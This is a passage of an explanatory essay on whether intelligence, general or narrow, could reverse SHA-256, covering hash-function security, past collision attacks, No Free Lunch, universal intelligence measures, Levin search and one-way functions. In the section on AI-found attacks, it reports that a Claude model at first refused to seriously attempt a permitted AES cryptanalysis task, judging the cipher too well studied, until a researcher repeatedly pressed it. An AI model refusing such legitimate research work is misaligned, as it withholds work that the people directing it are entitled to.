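Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
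```

In standard text encoding, "h" and "H" differ by a single bit. Changing that bit changed 125 of the 256 output bits, close to the average of 128 for two random strings. The two outputs match in three of their 64 hexadecimal digits, and chance would give about four.

### What the designers try to prevent

A preimage of an output is any input that the function maps to it, so "hello" is a preimage of the first string above. A function has preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find a preimage of a typical output. It has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible inputs than outputs. They are easier to find than preimages, since the attacker can choose both inputs and doesn't have to match a particular output.

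Preimage resistance protects only inputs that are hard to guess. Anyone can reverse the hash of "hello" by looking it up in a list of hashed words. Reversing a hash is hard when someone has picked the input at random from an enormous set.

SHA-256 pads its input and splits it into 512-bit blocks. It keeps a state of eight 32-bit numbers, which it updates in 64 steps for each block. Each step mixes in one number derived from the block, using only addition, bit rotation and simple logical operations. After the 64 steps, the function adds the state from before the block to the new state.

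Someone who knew the block could undo the steps one by one. An attacker trying to reverse the function doesn't know the block, but can try any block. The first 16 steps use the block's sixteen 32-bit numbers directly. A version with only those steps would be easy to reverse, because the attacker could choose numbers that produce the required output. The other 48 steps use numbers calculated from those 16, so changing a number to fix one step also changes many later steps. Nobody knows a practical way to choose numbers that work for all 64 steps.

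### The cost of blind search

Blind search means hashing one input after another until the required output appears. Each trial has one chance in 2^256 of succeeding, so the search takes 2^256 trials on average, or about 1.2 × 10^77.

The Bitcoin network gives an idea of how long that is. Its miners compete to find inputs whose hash is an unusually small number, and together they make roughly 10^21 trials per second, each applying SHA-256 twice. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the miners could use all this capacity to attack SHA-256, at one hash per trial, and that a quantum computer could perform a billion steps per second, far more than any existing machine could manage on this problem.

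| Task | Trials or steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a preimage by blind search | 2^256 | 4 × 10^48 years |
| Find a preimage with a quantum computer | about 2^128 | about 10^22 years |
| Find a collision by blind search | about 2^128 | about 11 billion years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old. Even if the estimate of the network's speed is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the first figure only changes from having 48 zeros to having 45 or 51.

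The quantum figure comes from an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. It begins with equal weight on every candidate input, and each step moves a little more weight to the right one. The number of steps needed is roughly the square root of the number of candidates. The steps must run in sequence, so dividing the job among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster.

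Finding a collision takes fewer trials because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Hashing 2^128 inputs gives about 2^255 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^256 of matching. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

If the function were truly random, there could be no smarter method than blind search. Imagine that someone chose the output for every input by tossing 256 coins and wrote the results in a book, where a solver may look up one input at a time. The outputs already seen give no information about the others, so each new look-up has one chance in 2^256 of success, however cleverly the solver chose it. After q look-ups, the total chance of success is at most q/2^256, which is about one in 7 × 10^16 for 2^200 look-ups. A superintelligence would do no better than a person choosing inputs at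 random, given the same number of look-ups. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's in this setting either.

Unlike a random function, SHA-256 has a complete description that fits on a few pages, so a solver can study that description as well as try inputs. Intelligence could help only by finding some way in which the function behaves differently from a random one.

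### A program that stores the answer

Yudkowsky uses hashes to show that a tiny program can do something no general mind could. Someone picks a long random string, publishes its hash, and writes a program that contains the string and prints it on request. The program can then produce the string that matches the hash, which nobody without the string can do if the hash function is secure.

His example refers to a function called SHA-4096, which doesn't exist. The real SHA functions with fixed output lengths produce at most 512 bits. If the secret string has 5,000 bits and the hash has 4,096, an average of 2^904 strings of that length share each hash, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the original string from the hash. The program would succeed only because its maker supplied the string to print.

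A shorter string avoids this problem. Suppose the secret is a random 200-bit string (25 bytes) hashed with SHA-256. The chance that any other 200-bit string has the same hash is about one in 7 × 10^16, so the hash almost certainly determines the answer. But there are 2^200 candidates, and the Bitcoin network would need about 5 × 10^31 years to try them all.

The program can reverse only one hash, and its maker chose the string first and then computed the hash from it, which is easy. Building such a program takes only a few coin tosses to pick the string and a standard tool to hash it. The program therefore doesn't show that reversing hashes is easy for a specialist.

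Yudkowsky allows that another agent could inspect the program or trick it into revealing the secret, which is like trying to beat Lee Sedol at Go by waking him with a telephone call. Spies often get round strong encryption similarly, by breaking into a computer at one end instead of attacking the mathematics. A general AI might be very good at stealing the secret this way, but it would not have reversed the hash.

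### Two different limits

Narrow programs have succeeded at chess and Go, but some narrow tasks may have no feasible specialised algorithm. Reversing SHA-256 is about as narrow as a task can be, and cryptographers have tried hard for more than twenty years without finding a feasible method. An algorithm that takes 10^48 years exists, but if SHA-256 is as strong as they believe, no feasible one does.

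General intelligence does not bring every narrow skill, though people sometimes imagine that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do anything a smaller program can. A small program that stores the secret string can output it, but a highly intelligent AI without the stored answer couldn't reliably name it.

Neither limit shows that reversing a hash requires general intelligence. Evidence for that would be a task that general systems can do and narrow ones can't, but both kinds of system fail to recover an unknown random input from its secure hash.

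Yudkowsky also warns against concluding too much from the stored answer. Some small programs solve problems that a superintelligence can't, so no intelligence is perfectly general. But he calls it a fallacy to argue from this that there is only a continuum of minds that solve more or fewer problems, and so nothing remarkable about how much more people can learn than chimpanzees. One of the names he suggests for it is the continuum fallacy, the mistake of denying a difference because no sharp line marks it.

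He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Neither a person nor a chimpanzee can reverse SHA-256, so the example doesn't shrink the difference between them. Placing the stored-answer program on the same scale isn't informative either. A scale that counted solved hashes would rank a sheet of paper with two secret strings on it above every mathematician. People stand out because of how much they can learn, and the program cannot learn anything.

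However, rejecting the fallacy does not explain the human ability, which might come from one central capacity or from many separate ones. Hash functions are not evidence either way. People designed them by deliberately removing every pattern they could find, and few other problems come from a process like that. A sceptic could still argue that many practical problems are more like hashes than they look, since a tiny disturbance in the atmosphere today, for example, can change the weather a month from now.

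### Why a near miss gives no help

In Go, a slightly better player wins slightly more games, so AlphaGo Zero could begin with almost random moves and improve a little at a time.

A hash gives no such feedback. If an input is correct except for one letter, its output differs from the target in about half the bits, as it would for any other wrong input. Even if a candidate's output matches the target in 160 bits instead of the usual 128, the solver has no reason to try similar inputs. A program that tried to learn by trial and error would find out only that each guess was wrong, until it hit the answer by luck.

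A combination lock with ten dials shows how much partial feedback matters. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 trials. If the lock is silent and opens only when all ten digits are right, the thief may need ten billion. Both locks have exact rules and an answer that is easy to check.

Bitcoin is a long-running test of whether anyone can do better than trial and error, because miners earn money for each sufficiently small hash they find. The best-known shortcut, AsicBoost, saves about a fifth of the work by reusing parts of calculations, but it doesn't help miners predict which inputs are likely to succeed.

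Weakened functions do leak useful signals. Most ciphers and hash functions repeat a simple operation over many rounds, and researchers test them by removing some of the rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) gives figures for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, which has at least ten rounds. The best attack takes about 2^16 operations on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven. The paper also mentions that Aron Gohr trained a neural network in 2019 to detect patterns in a small cipher called Speck. Machine learning can therefore be useful when enough of a pattern survives for a network to detect.

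### What is proved and what people only believe

Nobody has proved that SHA-256, or any other practical hash function, is one-way, meaning easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. The proof about the gigantic book applies only to random functions. The main evidence that practical hash functions are one-way is that many capable people have tried to reverse them and failed.

A proof that any one-way function exists, in the sense used in complexity theory, would also settle P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If so, a computer could quickly invert any function that is quick to compute, so no one-way function could exist. At the end of November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated P versus NP as an open question in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already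 cracked math secrets*.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that SHA-256 is hard to reverse. It might show only that some rare cases are hard, while a hash function needs almost every case to be hard. As with Go, such results also concern ever larger problems, while SHA-256 has a fixed size. Its users need a proof that inverting SHA-256 itself takes an impractical number of operations, and nobody knows how to provide one.

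In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a faster algorithm that its model had found. The hypothesis is a conjecture about satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. It states, roughly, that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Reversing SHA-256 can be written as a satisfiability problem with tens of thousands of variables, but hash functions are as safe as before. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the fastest version of the algorithm is still an exhaustive search whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The refutation does show that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard.

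### How hash functions have failed

Two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, are no longer safe for many uses because people found collisions. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first full MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now produce one in seconds. In 2008, researchers used this weakness to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They needed about 2^63 hash computations, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than blind search would take.

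In these attacks, the attacker changes a message in a carefully chosen way and follows how the difference spreads through the function's steps. In a good function, the spread looks random. Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that some patterns of change in SHA-1 were exceptionally likely, and attackers used them to make the differences cancel out at the end.

An attack of this kind does not reverse a hash, because the attacker chooses both messages and must control how they differ. Someone who wants a preimage starts with an output that someone else supplied. The table compares the main published attacks with blind search.

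| Function | Aim | Steps attacked | Cost of attack | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | collision | 64 of 64 | seconds | 2^64 |
| MD5 | preimage | 64 of 64 | about 2^123 | 2^128 |
| SHA-1 | collision | 80 of 80 | about 2^63 | 2^80 |
| SHA-256 | collision | 31 of 64 | done in practice in 2024 | 2^128 |
| SHA-256 | preimage | 45 of 64 | about 2^255.5 | 2^256 |

MD5 has been broken for collisions since 2004 but still has no practical preimage attack. A preimage attack on SHA-256, published in 2012, covers more than two-thirds of the function's steps but saves less than a third of the work of a brute-force search.

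Resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to the other. Aumasson cites VSH, a hash function whose designers proved it collision resistant, assuming that a certain number theory problem is hard. It later turned out not to be preimage resistant, and the mathematical structure that made the proof possible helped the attackers.

A different method works against any function if the set of likely inputs is small enough, such as a trillion likely passwords. In 1980, the American cryptographer Martin Hellman showed how to do most of the search in advance. The attacker hashes a likely password, turns the hash into another password by a fixed rule, and repeats these two steps thousands of times to form a chain. The attacker builds many such chains and stores only the first and last items of each in a table. To reverse a new hash, the attacker continues the chain from it until an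 item matches a stored end, then rebuilds the matching chain from its beginning to find the password just before the hash.

For a trillion passwords, Hellman's method needs about 100 million table entries and 100 million operations per hash. Without a table, each hash would take up to a trillion operations, and a complete table would need a trillion entries. But preparing the chains takes about as much work as one full blind search, so the method is hopeless for an input with 2^200 possibilities. Websites can also defeat it for passwords by adding a different random string to each password before hashing, because the attacker would then need a new table for every string.

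### What AI found in 2026

Fluri and colleagues describe cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, as so far reserved for a small community of human experts. But in July 2026, the American company Anthropic published two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a version of its language model Claude. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the model found them.

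The more damaging attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. A digital signature proves who sent a message, and HAWK's designers wanted theirs to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, but another worked out how to use it.

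The process took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice about organising the work. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, though Aumasson notes that HAWK-512 now offers at most 108 bits of security, not the intended 128. Two rounds of expert review had missed the weakness. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme.

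The other attack is on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far from practical, since the attacker would have to get about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. At first the model refused to seriously attempt the problem, on the grounds that the cipher was too well studied. It found the attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Finding the method took a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

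Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic published further lattice results in November, found by unreleased versions of Claude. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptographic schemes more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm's advantage appears when the lattice's degree, one measure of its size, is extremely large. The standard schemes use degrees of only 256, 512 or 1,024.

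In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two main US standards. They expect the attack to improve but do not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them.

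AI has so far done little to weaken hash functions. In July, Anthropic reported improved attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a newer hash function, but the gains were less than tenfold. A tenfold gain in reversing SHA-256 would remove one of the 48 zeros from the time needed. Fluri and colleagues built a set of 191 test tasks that includes 50 hash functions that lost a US competition to choose a new standard, but not the winner, SHA-3, or SHA-256. Five AI models together found practical attacks on many older schemes in the set, but the new flaws that the researchers highlight are in encryption schemes.

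Aumasson, who has designed hash functions, is confident that language models will not break the established ones. The HAWK and lattice attacks exploit mathematical structure, which designers of hash functions try to eliminate. Aumasson quotes another cryptographer, Matthew Green, who compares the result to a tractor driven into quicksand and buried under cement. More intelligence is unlikely to help much if there is nothing orderly to understand. Aumasson adds that experts have spent thousands of hours on these functions, with extensive help from computers, and have mostly confirmed that versions with fewer rounds are easier to break.

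This is a better argument than most predictions about what machines cannot do, because it is based on a feature of the task that should defeat any solver. But MD5 and SHA-1 were also messy functions made from simple operations, and people found patterns in them. Newer functions have a larger margin of safety, though nobody can prove that it is large enough. Published results also may not include everything that AI companies have found. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and their phrase is too vague to show whether those systems include any hash function.

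In the successful attacks, the model's broad abilities helped find the weakness, and a narrow program could then exploit it. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the finished HAWK-256 attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. That program does not need to read papers or think of new ideas. Fluri and colleagues separate the two stages in their tests by requiring a model to submit a self-contained script, which a checking program then runs against fresh secret data.

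If SHA-256 has a weakness that makes reversal feasible, finding it may take the ability to read widely, invent mathematics and design experiments. But the program that then reversed the hashes could be as narrow as the rule for winning at Nim. Even the discovery might not strictly require general intelligence, because specialised software already does much of the searching for patterns in hash functions.

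## Whether one method can serve every problem

The rule for Nim, AlphaGo's networks and the attack on HAWK have almost nothing in common. Each exploits the structure of its own task, while a general intelligence would need to do well at all of these tasks. Whether any single method could do that depends on which problems it must solve and how much computation it may use.

### When every problem is equally likely

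Suppose a problem consists of a finite number of points, each with a hidden value. A method looks at one new point after another, hoping to find a high value, and may use what it has seen to decide where to look next. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if all possible problems are equally likely, every method does equally well on average, including random guessing. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, any number of looks m and any sequence of values d,

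Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every possible problem f, and P is the probability that the method's first m evaluations produce exactly the values d.

The smallest case has two points, each holding a 0 or a 1, which makes four problems: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A method that starts on the left finds a 1 immediately in two of them, 10 and 11, and a method that starts on the right also does so in two, 01 and 11.

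A less trivial check uses three points, A, B and C. The steady method reads A and then B. The reactive method reads C first, then B if C holds a 1 or A if C holds a 0.

| Values at A, B, C | Steady method sees | Reactive method sees |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
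| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both columns, each of the four possible results appears exactly twice. The reactive method finds a 1 in problem 001, where the steady method misses it, and the reverse happens in 010. A cleverer method would do no better, because exactly half of the problems that match the values seen so far have a 1 at any given unseen point. The same is true for a solver looking up hashes in a book filled in by coin tosses.

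The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, and nearly all possible problems are patternless, so it does not prove that general intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes claim. For example, a problem that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of 20 bits is a table with just over a million entries, and fewer than one in 2^100 of these tables has a description even 100 bits shorter than the table itself. The problems people work on come from rules, physical processes or other people, and mostly have much shorter descriptions. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a similar argument from Chollet, that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so its problems are not a uniform sample.

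Wolpert and Macready agree that no practical class of problems is uniform, but they warn that structure helps only a method that matches it. Averaged over every possible kind of structure, all methods again perform equally well. The AI researcher Yann LeCun illustrates a mismatch with a thought experiment, which Yampolskiy also quotes. A surgeon cuts the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve and reconnects them in a random order. The brain receives the same information as before, but it is built for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image, and LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. A method without that built-in assumption could in principle work out the arrangement by detecting which fibres tend to be active together, but it would need time and data that an ordinary infant does not.

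Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms. But the theorem still applies, because a set of algorithms combined with a rule for choosing among them is itself an algorithm. A better way to escape it is to learn about a problem by some means other than testing candidate solutions. The theorem covers only methods that rely on such tests, and its measure of performance is the number of tests, not computing time. It therefore doesn't cover a system that can read the rules of Go before playing.

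### Giving simple worlds more weight

If equal weights are wrong, a measure of general ability needs other weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one that favours simple environments. They describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define it formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and μ is an environment, which supplies them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

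Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the simpler rule is more likely to be right.

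Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns almost no reward outside chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner, which is similar to Michie's matchboxes, would play chess very badly, but it scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

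An agent can therefore get a high score and still fail at particular tasks. Suppose the shortest program that describes chess as an environment is 1,000 bits long. Perfect play then adds at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score, so an agent that lost every game could still score extremely close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter say only that a very high score implies good results in most simple environments and reasonable results in many complex ones.

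AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by simplicity, works out all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in every environment where any general agent can achieve this.

Nobody can build AIXI because no program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of more than a million bits. That program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Even with K available, working out all possible futures would be infeasible. The score Υ cannot be computed exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) call it "only asymptotically computable" in *An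 Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, so a practical test can only estimate it.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for all of chess, and Deep Blue might then outscore the crude learner. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of language can change rankings, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but makes a more basic objection, rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The measure makes the idea of general intelligence precise, but its preference for simplicity is an assumption about which problems matter.

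### Running every program at once

In 1973 the Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin described a general method that, unlike AIXI, a computer can run. It works on any problem whose solutions a program can check, such as finding an input that produces a given hash. The method runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of l bits 1/2^l of the time, and checks everything they print until an answer is correct. No complete program in the language can be the beginning of another, which guarantees that the shares add up to no more than the whole.

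The cost is easy to work out. Suppose some program of l bits would find a solution, and have it checked, in t steps. After the search has run for T steps altogether, that program has received T/2^l of them. It therefore finishes when T/2^l = t, which gives

T = 2^l × t

Apart from the overhead of switching between programs, the search takes at most 2^L times as long as the best program, where L is that program's length. It may finish sooner if another program finds a solution first.

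| Length of the best program | Largest slowdown | If the best program takes one second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | about 3 × 10^293 years |

A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, and few useful programs are that short. Even the table of 627 moves for perfect tic-tac-toe takes about 2,000 bits. A student could write a minimax program in an afternoon that computes the table, and it would be shorter, but it would probably still need a few hundred bits. Levin's method would eventually master tic-tac-toe, but for a 300-bit program its slowdown factor would be about 2^300, or 2 × 10^90.

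In theory, Levin's search is still as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, which doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If P equals NP, the search finds any quickly checkable solution in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the constant might be 10^301 or far larger, so the search could still be too slow for anyone to notice. In *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, Levin (2003) lists as an open problem whether some general search could keep the factor below a fixed number, such as 10, against any competing program on large enough problems.

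Given unlimited time, a general method can therefore replace every specialised one for problems whose solutions can be checked, but it may take too long to find even a specialised program that fits on half a page. Levin's search is also no faster than guessing when it has to recover a random 200-bit secret from a secure hash, because a program that prints the secret needs about 200 bits.

The slowdown depends on the language, as Legg and Hutter's weights do, so a well-chosen language can reduce it. Suppose a language has 32 ready-made building blocks, such as "list the legal moves" and "take the largest value". Each block takes five bits to name, so a program made of four blocks takes 20 bits, while spelling it out from scratch might take thousands. Experienced programmers do something similar when they try combinations of ideas that have worked before. A general method becomes practical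 when it has the right blocks, and the same blocks serve different tasks better when those tasks have more in common.

### Learning by inverting functions

Inverting one fixed hash function is a narrow skill, but being able to invert every easily computed function would amount to a general ability to learn and predict.

A source of data can be treated as a program that turns hidden random bits into a series of observations. The bits might choose a starting number and a step, so that the source prints 2, 4, 6, 8. Producing the observations from the bits is easy. To predict the next observation, an inverter works backwards to bits that would have produced the series so far, then runs the program one step further. Here it finds a start of 2 and a step of 2, and predicts 10.

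Usually many settings of the bits fit the observations, and an inverter that always returned the same one could mislead. If two-thirds of the fitting settings continue with 10 and the rest with 58, a good predictor should predict 10 two-thirds of the time. The inverter therefore has to pick at random among all the settings that fit. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990) that it can do this if one-way functions do not exist.

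*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives an exact modern statement of their theorem, which is that "universal extrapolation" is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation is possible if, for every efficient process that turns random bits into an output, and every margin of error 1/p(n), where n is the size of the problem and p is a polynomial, some efficient program can take an output and produce bits that might have led to it. The resulting pairs of bits and output must be statistically within the margin of the real pairs. The program has to succeed only for infinitely many sizes, and may use different stored advice for each.

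The process in this theorem is known, but a learner usually faces an unknown one. The hidden bits can include the source's own program, so inverting the whole process also recovers a plausible program. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) credits Hirahara and Nanashima with proving that, if one-way functions do not exist, a learner can predict arbitrary sequences from processes with limited running time. It also notes that, roughly speaking, a time-limited version of the simplicity weights can be computed efficiently if and only if one-way functions do not exist. In that case, a real computer could apply AIXI's preference for simple explanations, at least for prediction.

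If one-way functions exist, anyone can use one to stretch a short secret into a long sequence that no efficient method can tell from coin tosses. No efficient learner can predict this sequence, even though its source is simple. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) states that no efficient learner can therefore handle every efficiently generated source, even with polynomially many observations and a constant allowance for error.

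In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) compare five degrees of general learning ability, which they call "learning paradises". In the strongest, one algorithm predicts any sequence from an efficient source, and its running time and the number of observations it needs grow only polynomially with the length of the source's program. In Levin's search, the bound on running time doubles with each additional bit of program length. In the weakest paradise, a learner guesses the outputs of an unknown small circuit slightly better than a coin toss, averaged over circuits and inputs. Secure cryptography rules out all five. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the successes of ordinary machine learning don't contradict this, because they come with no guarantee for arbitrary circuits.

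If hash functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, then one-way functions exist, and no efficient learner, however general, can find every simple pattern. The simple patterns that learners miss may be rare outside cryptography.

### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes five worlds compatible with what mathematicians have proved. He imagines a teacher who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss by setting problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers the teacher can show to the class.

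| World | How the teacher fares | One-way functions |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Gauss can solve anything whose answer is quick to check | no |
| Heuristica | hard problems exist, but finding one is itself hard | no |
| Pessiland | hard problems are easy to find, but the teacher can't solve them either | no |
| Minicrypt | the teacher can create hard problems along with their answers | yes |
| Cryptomania | the teacher and another pupil can also agree on a secret answer in front of Gauss | yes |

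In Algorithmica, a hypothetical world where P equals NP or nearly so, a computer could learn any task that people do by finding the simplest program that fits an expert's examples. Impagliazzo assumes that such a program exists and that the fast algorithms are fast enough to use. He thought the real world most resembled Cryptomania, where public-key methods let strangers communicate privately, but he called the evidence fragile.

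Pessiland has no one-way functions, which makes it possible to learn what an unknown algorithm does by watching typical inputs and outputs. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore suggested renaming it "Learnabilica". But Impagliazzo expects general methods of solving problems to fail there in most fields. A system there could predict the world very well and still be unable to find a good timetable or a short proof. Since general intelligence includes acting well, a universal inverter would supply only part of it. A closely related question, which Goldberg and colleagues list as open, is whether an efficient way to estimate how far data can be compressed would also make NP problems easy, even on average.

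Pessiland may be impossible. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) study the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that explains most of a set of examples. They measure the complexity of the examples by a number ℓ. Finding an estimate within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ is hard on average if and only if some NP problems are hard on average. Finding one within a factor of some constant times ℓ is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. Closing the narrow gap between these two factors would rule out Pessiland, but they say this will take new ideas.

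### A single puzzle as hard as any function

A universal inverter would need to handle only one function, which Levin constructed in 1987. This function is one-way if any function is. Its input contains a program and some data. The function runs the program on the data for a limited time and outputs the program together with the result. Anyone who could reliably invert this function could invert every other easily computed function by inserting that function's program.

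"Reliably" is a strict condition. About one random input in 2^20 (roughly a million) begins with any given 20-bit program, so an inverter that failed on only one input in a million might fail every time that program appeared. *New Combinatorial Complete One-Way Functions* (2008) calls Levin's function "useless" in practice, and Levin wanted an example that did not mention computers.

Levin found such a function in 2003, based on a puzzle with square tiles that have a letter at each corner. Two tiles may touch only if their letters match where they meet. The player receives a set of permitted tiles and the top row of a large square, and fills in a tile wherever exactly one kind fits. The function's output is the bottom row, together with the set of permitted tiles. Inverting the function means finding a top row that leads to a given bottom row. Levin proved that this function is one-way if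 and only if one-way functions exist, because each row of tiles can record one step of a computation, so a suitable set of tiles can imitate any program.

An efficient solver for this puzzle could handle only tiles, so it would be narrow by the usual test. But a programmer could turn it into a general predictor by translating any easily computed function into tiles and translating the solver's answers back. This is a stronger connection than Chow's AI-completeness, which requires only that the builders' methods carry over to other tasks.

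Nobody has proved anything similar about SHA-256 or found a way to translate other functions into it. A program that reversed SHA-256 would show that this one design had failed, but it might not help with learning anything else.

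## How much different tasks have in common

A programmer can translate any easily computed function into Levin's tile puzzle, but nobody knows a similar translation between designing a bridge and negotiating a contract, or between most other tasks people do for a living. How much those tasks have in common is a question of fact, and people who have thought about it for decades disagree widely.

### Blue cars, red cars and cats

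In his essay on general intelligence, Yudkowsky describes two extremes in how much tasks have in common. He illustrates one with a proposal to make AI safe by building a machine that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He replies that this is like asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The work is nearly the same, so the builders would have to add something special to stop their system driving red cars, and if the addition failed, the system would drive both. His imaginary opponent objects that the cars are not identical, that they go to different places, and that a program made only for blue cars would be more efficient. But nobody can list in advance every road a blue car will meet, and a driver who can cope with all of them can also drive a red car.

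At the other extreme, tic-tac-toe and recognising cats in photographs have almost nothing in common. A program that labels pictures of cats can use features such as fur and ears, which are not in the table of 627 moves, and it has no use for tic-tac-toe tactics such as forks.

Yudkowsky asks how far apart two tasks are, meaning how much somebody would have to change a natural design for a system that does one to get a system that does the other. He thinks people's answers depend on how far they believe important problems break down into the same subproblems, and on whether they believe general intelligence is a good way to solve them compared with specialised algorithms. He adds that a specialised algorithm is an alternative only if a general intelligence could not develop it for itself with a reasonable amount of computation or data.

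Suppose each of ten skills takes 10 units of training, and 8 of those units are the same for all ten. Ten separate systems need 100 units in total, while a single system that learns the shared part once needs 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. If the skills share nothing, the single system also needs 100, and it may do each task worse because the skills share its limited capacity. Training only one skill takes 10 units whether or not it overlaps with the others, so building a specialist can make sense even when the overlap is large.

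### Yudkowsky's case for a large overlap

Humans are better than every other primate at shipbuilding, chemistry, law and space travel. None of these existed while the human brain was evolving, so natural selection cannot have provided a separate instinct for each. Yudkowsky concludes that some set of improvements, perhaps including new mental algorithms as well as a bigger brain, must help with subproblems that all these activities share.

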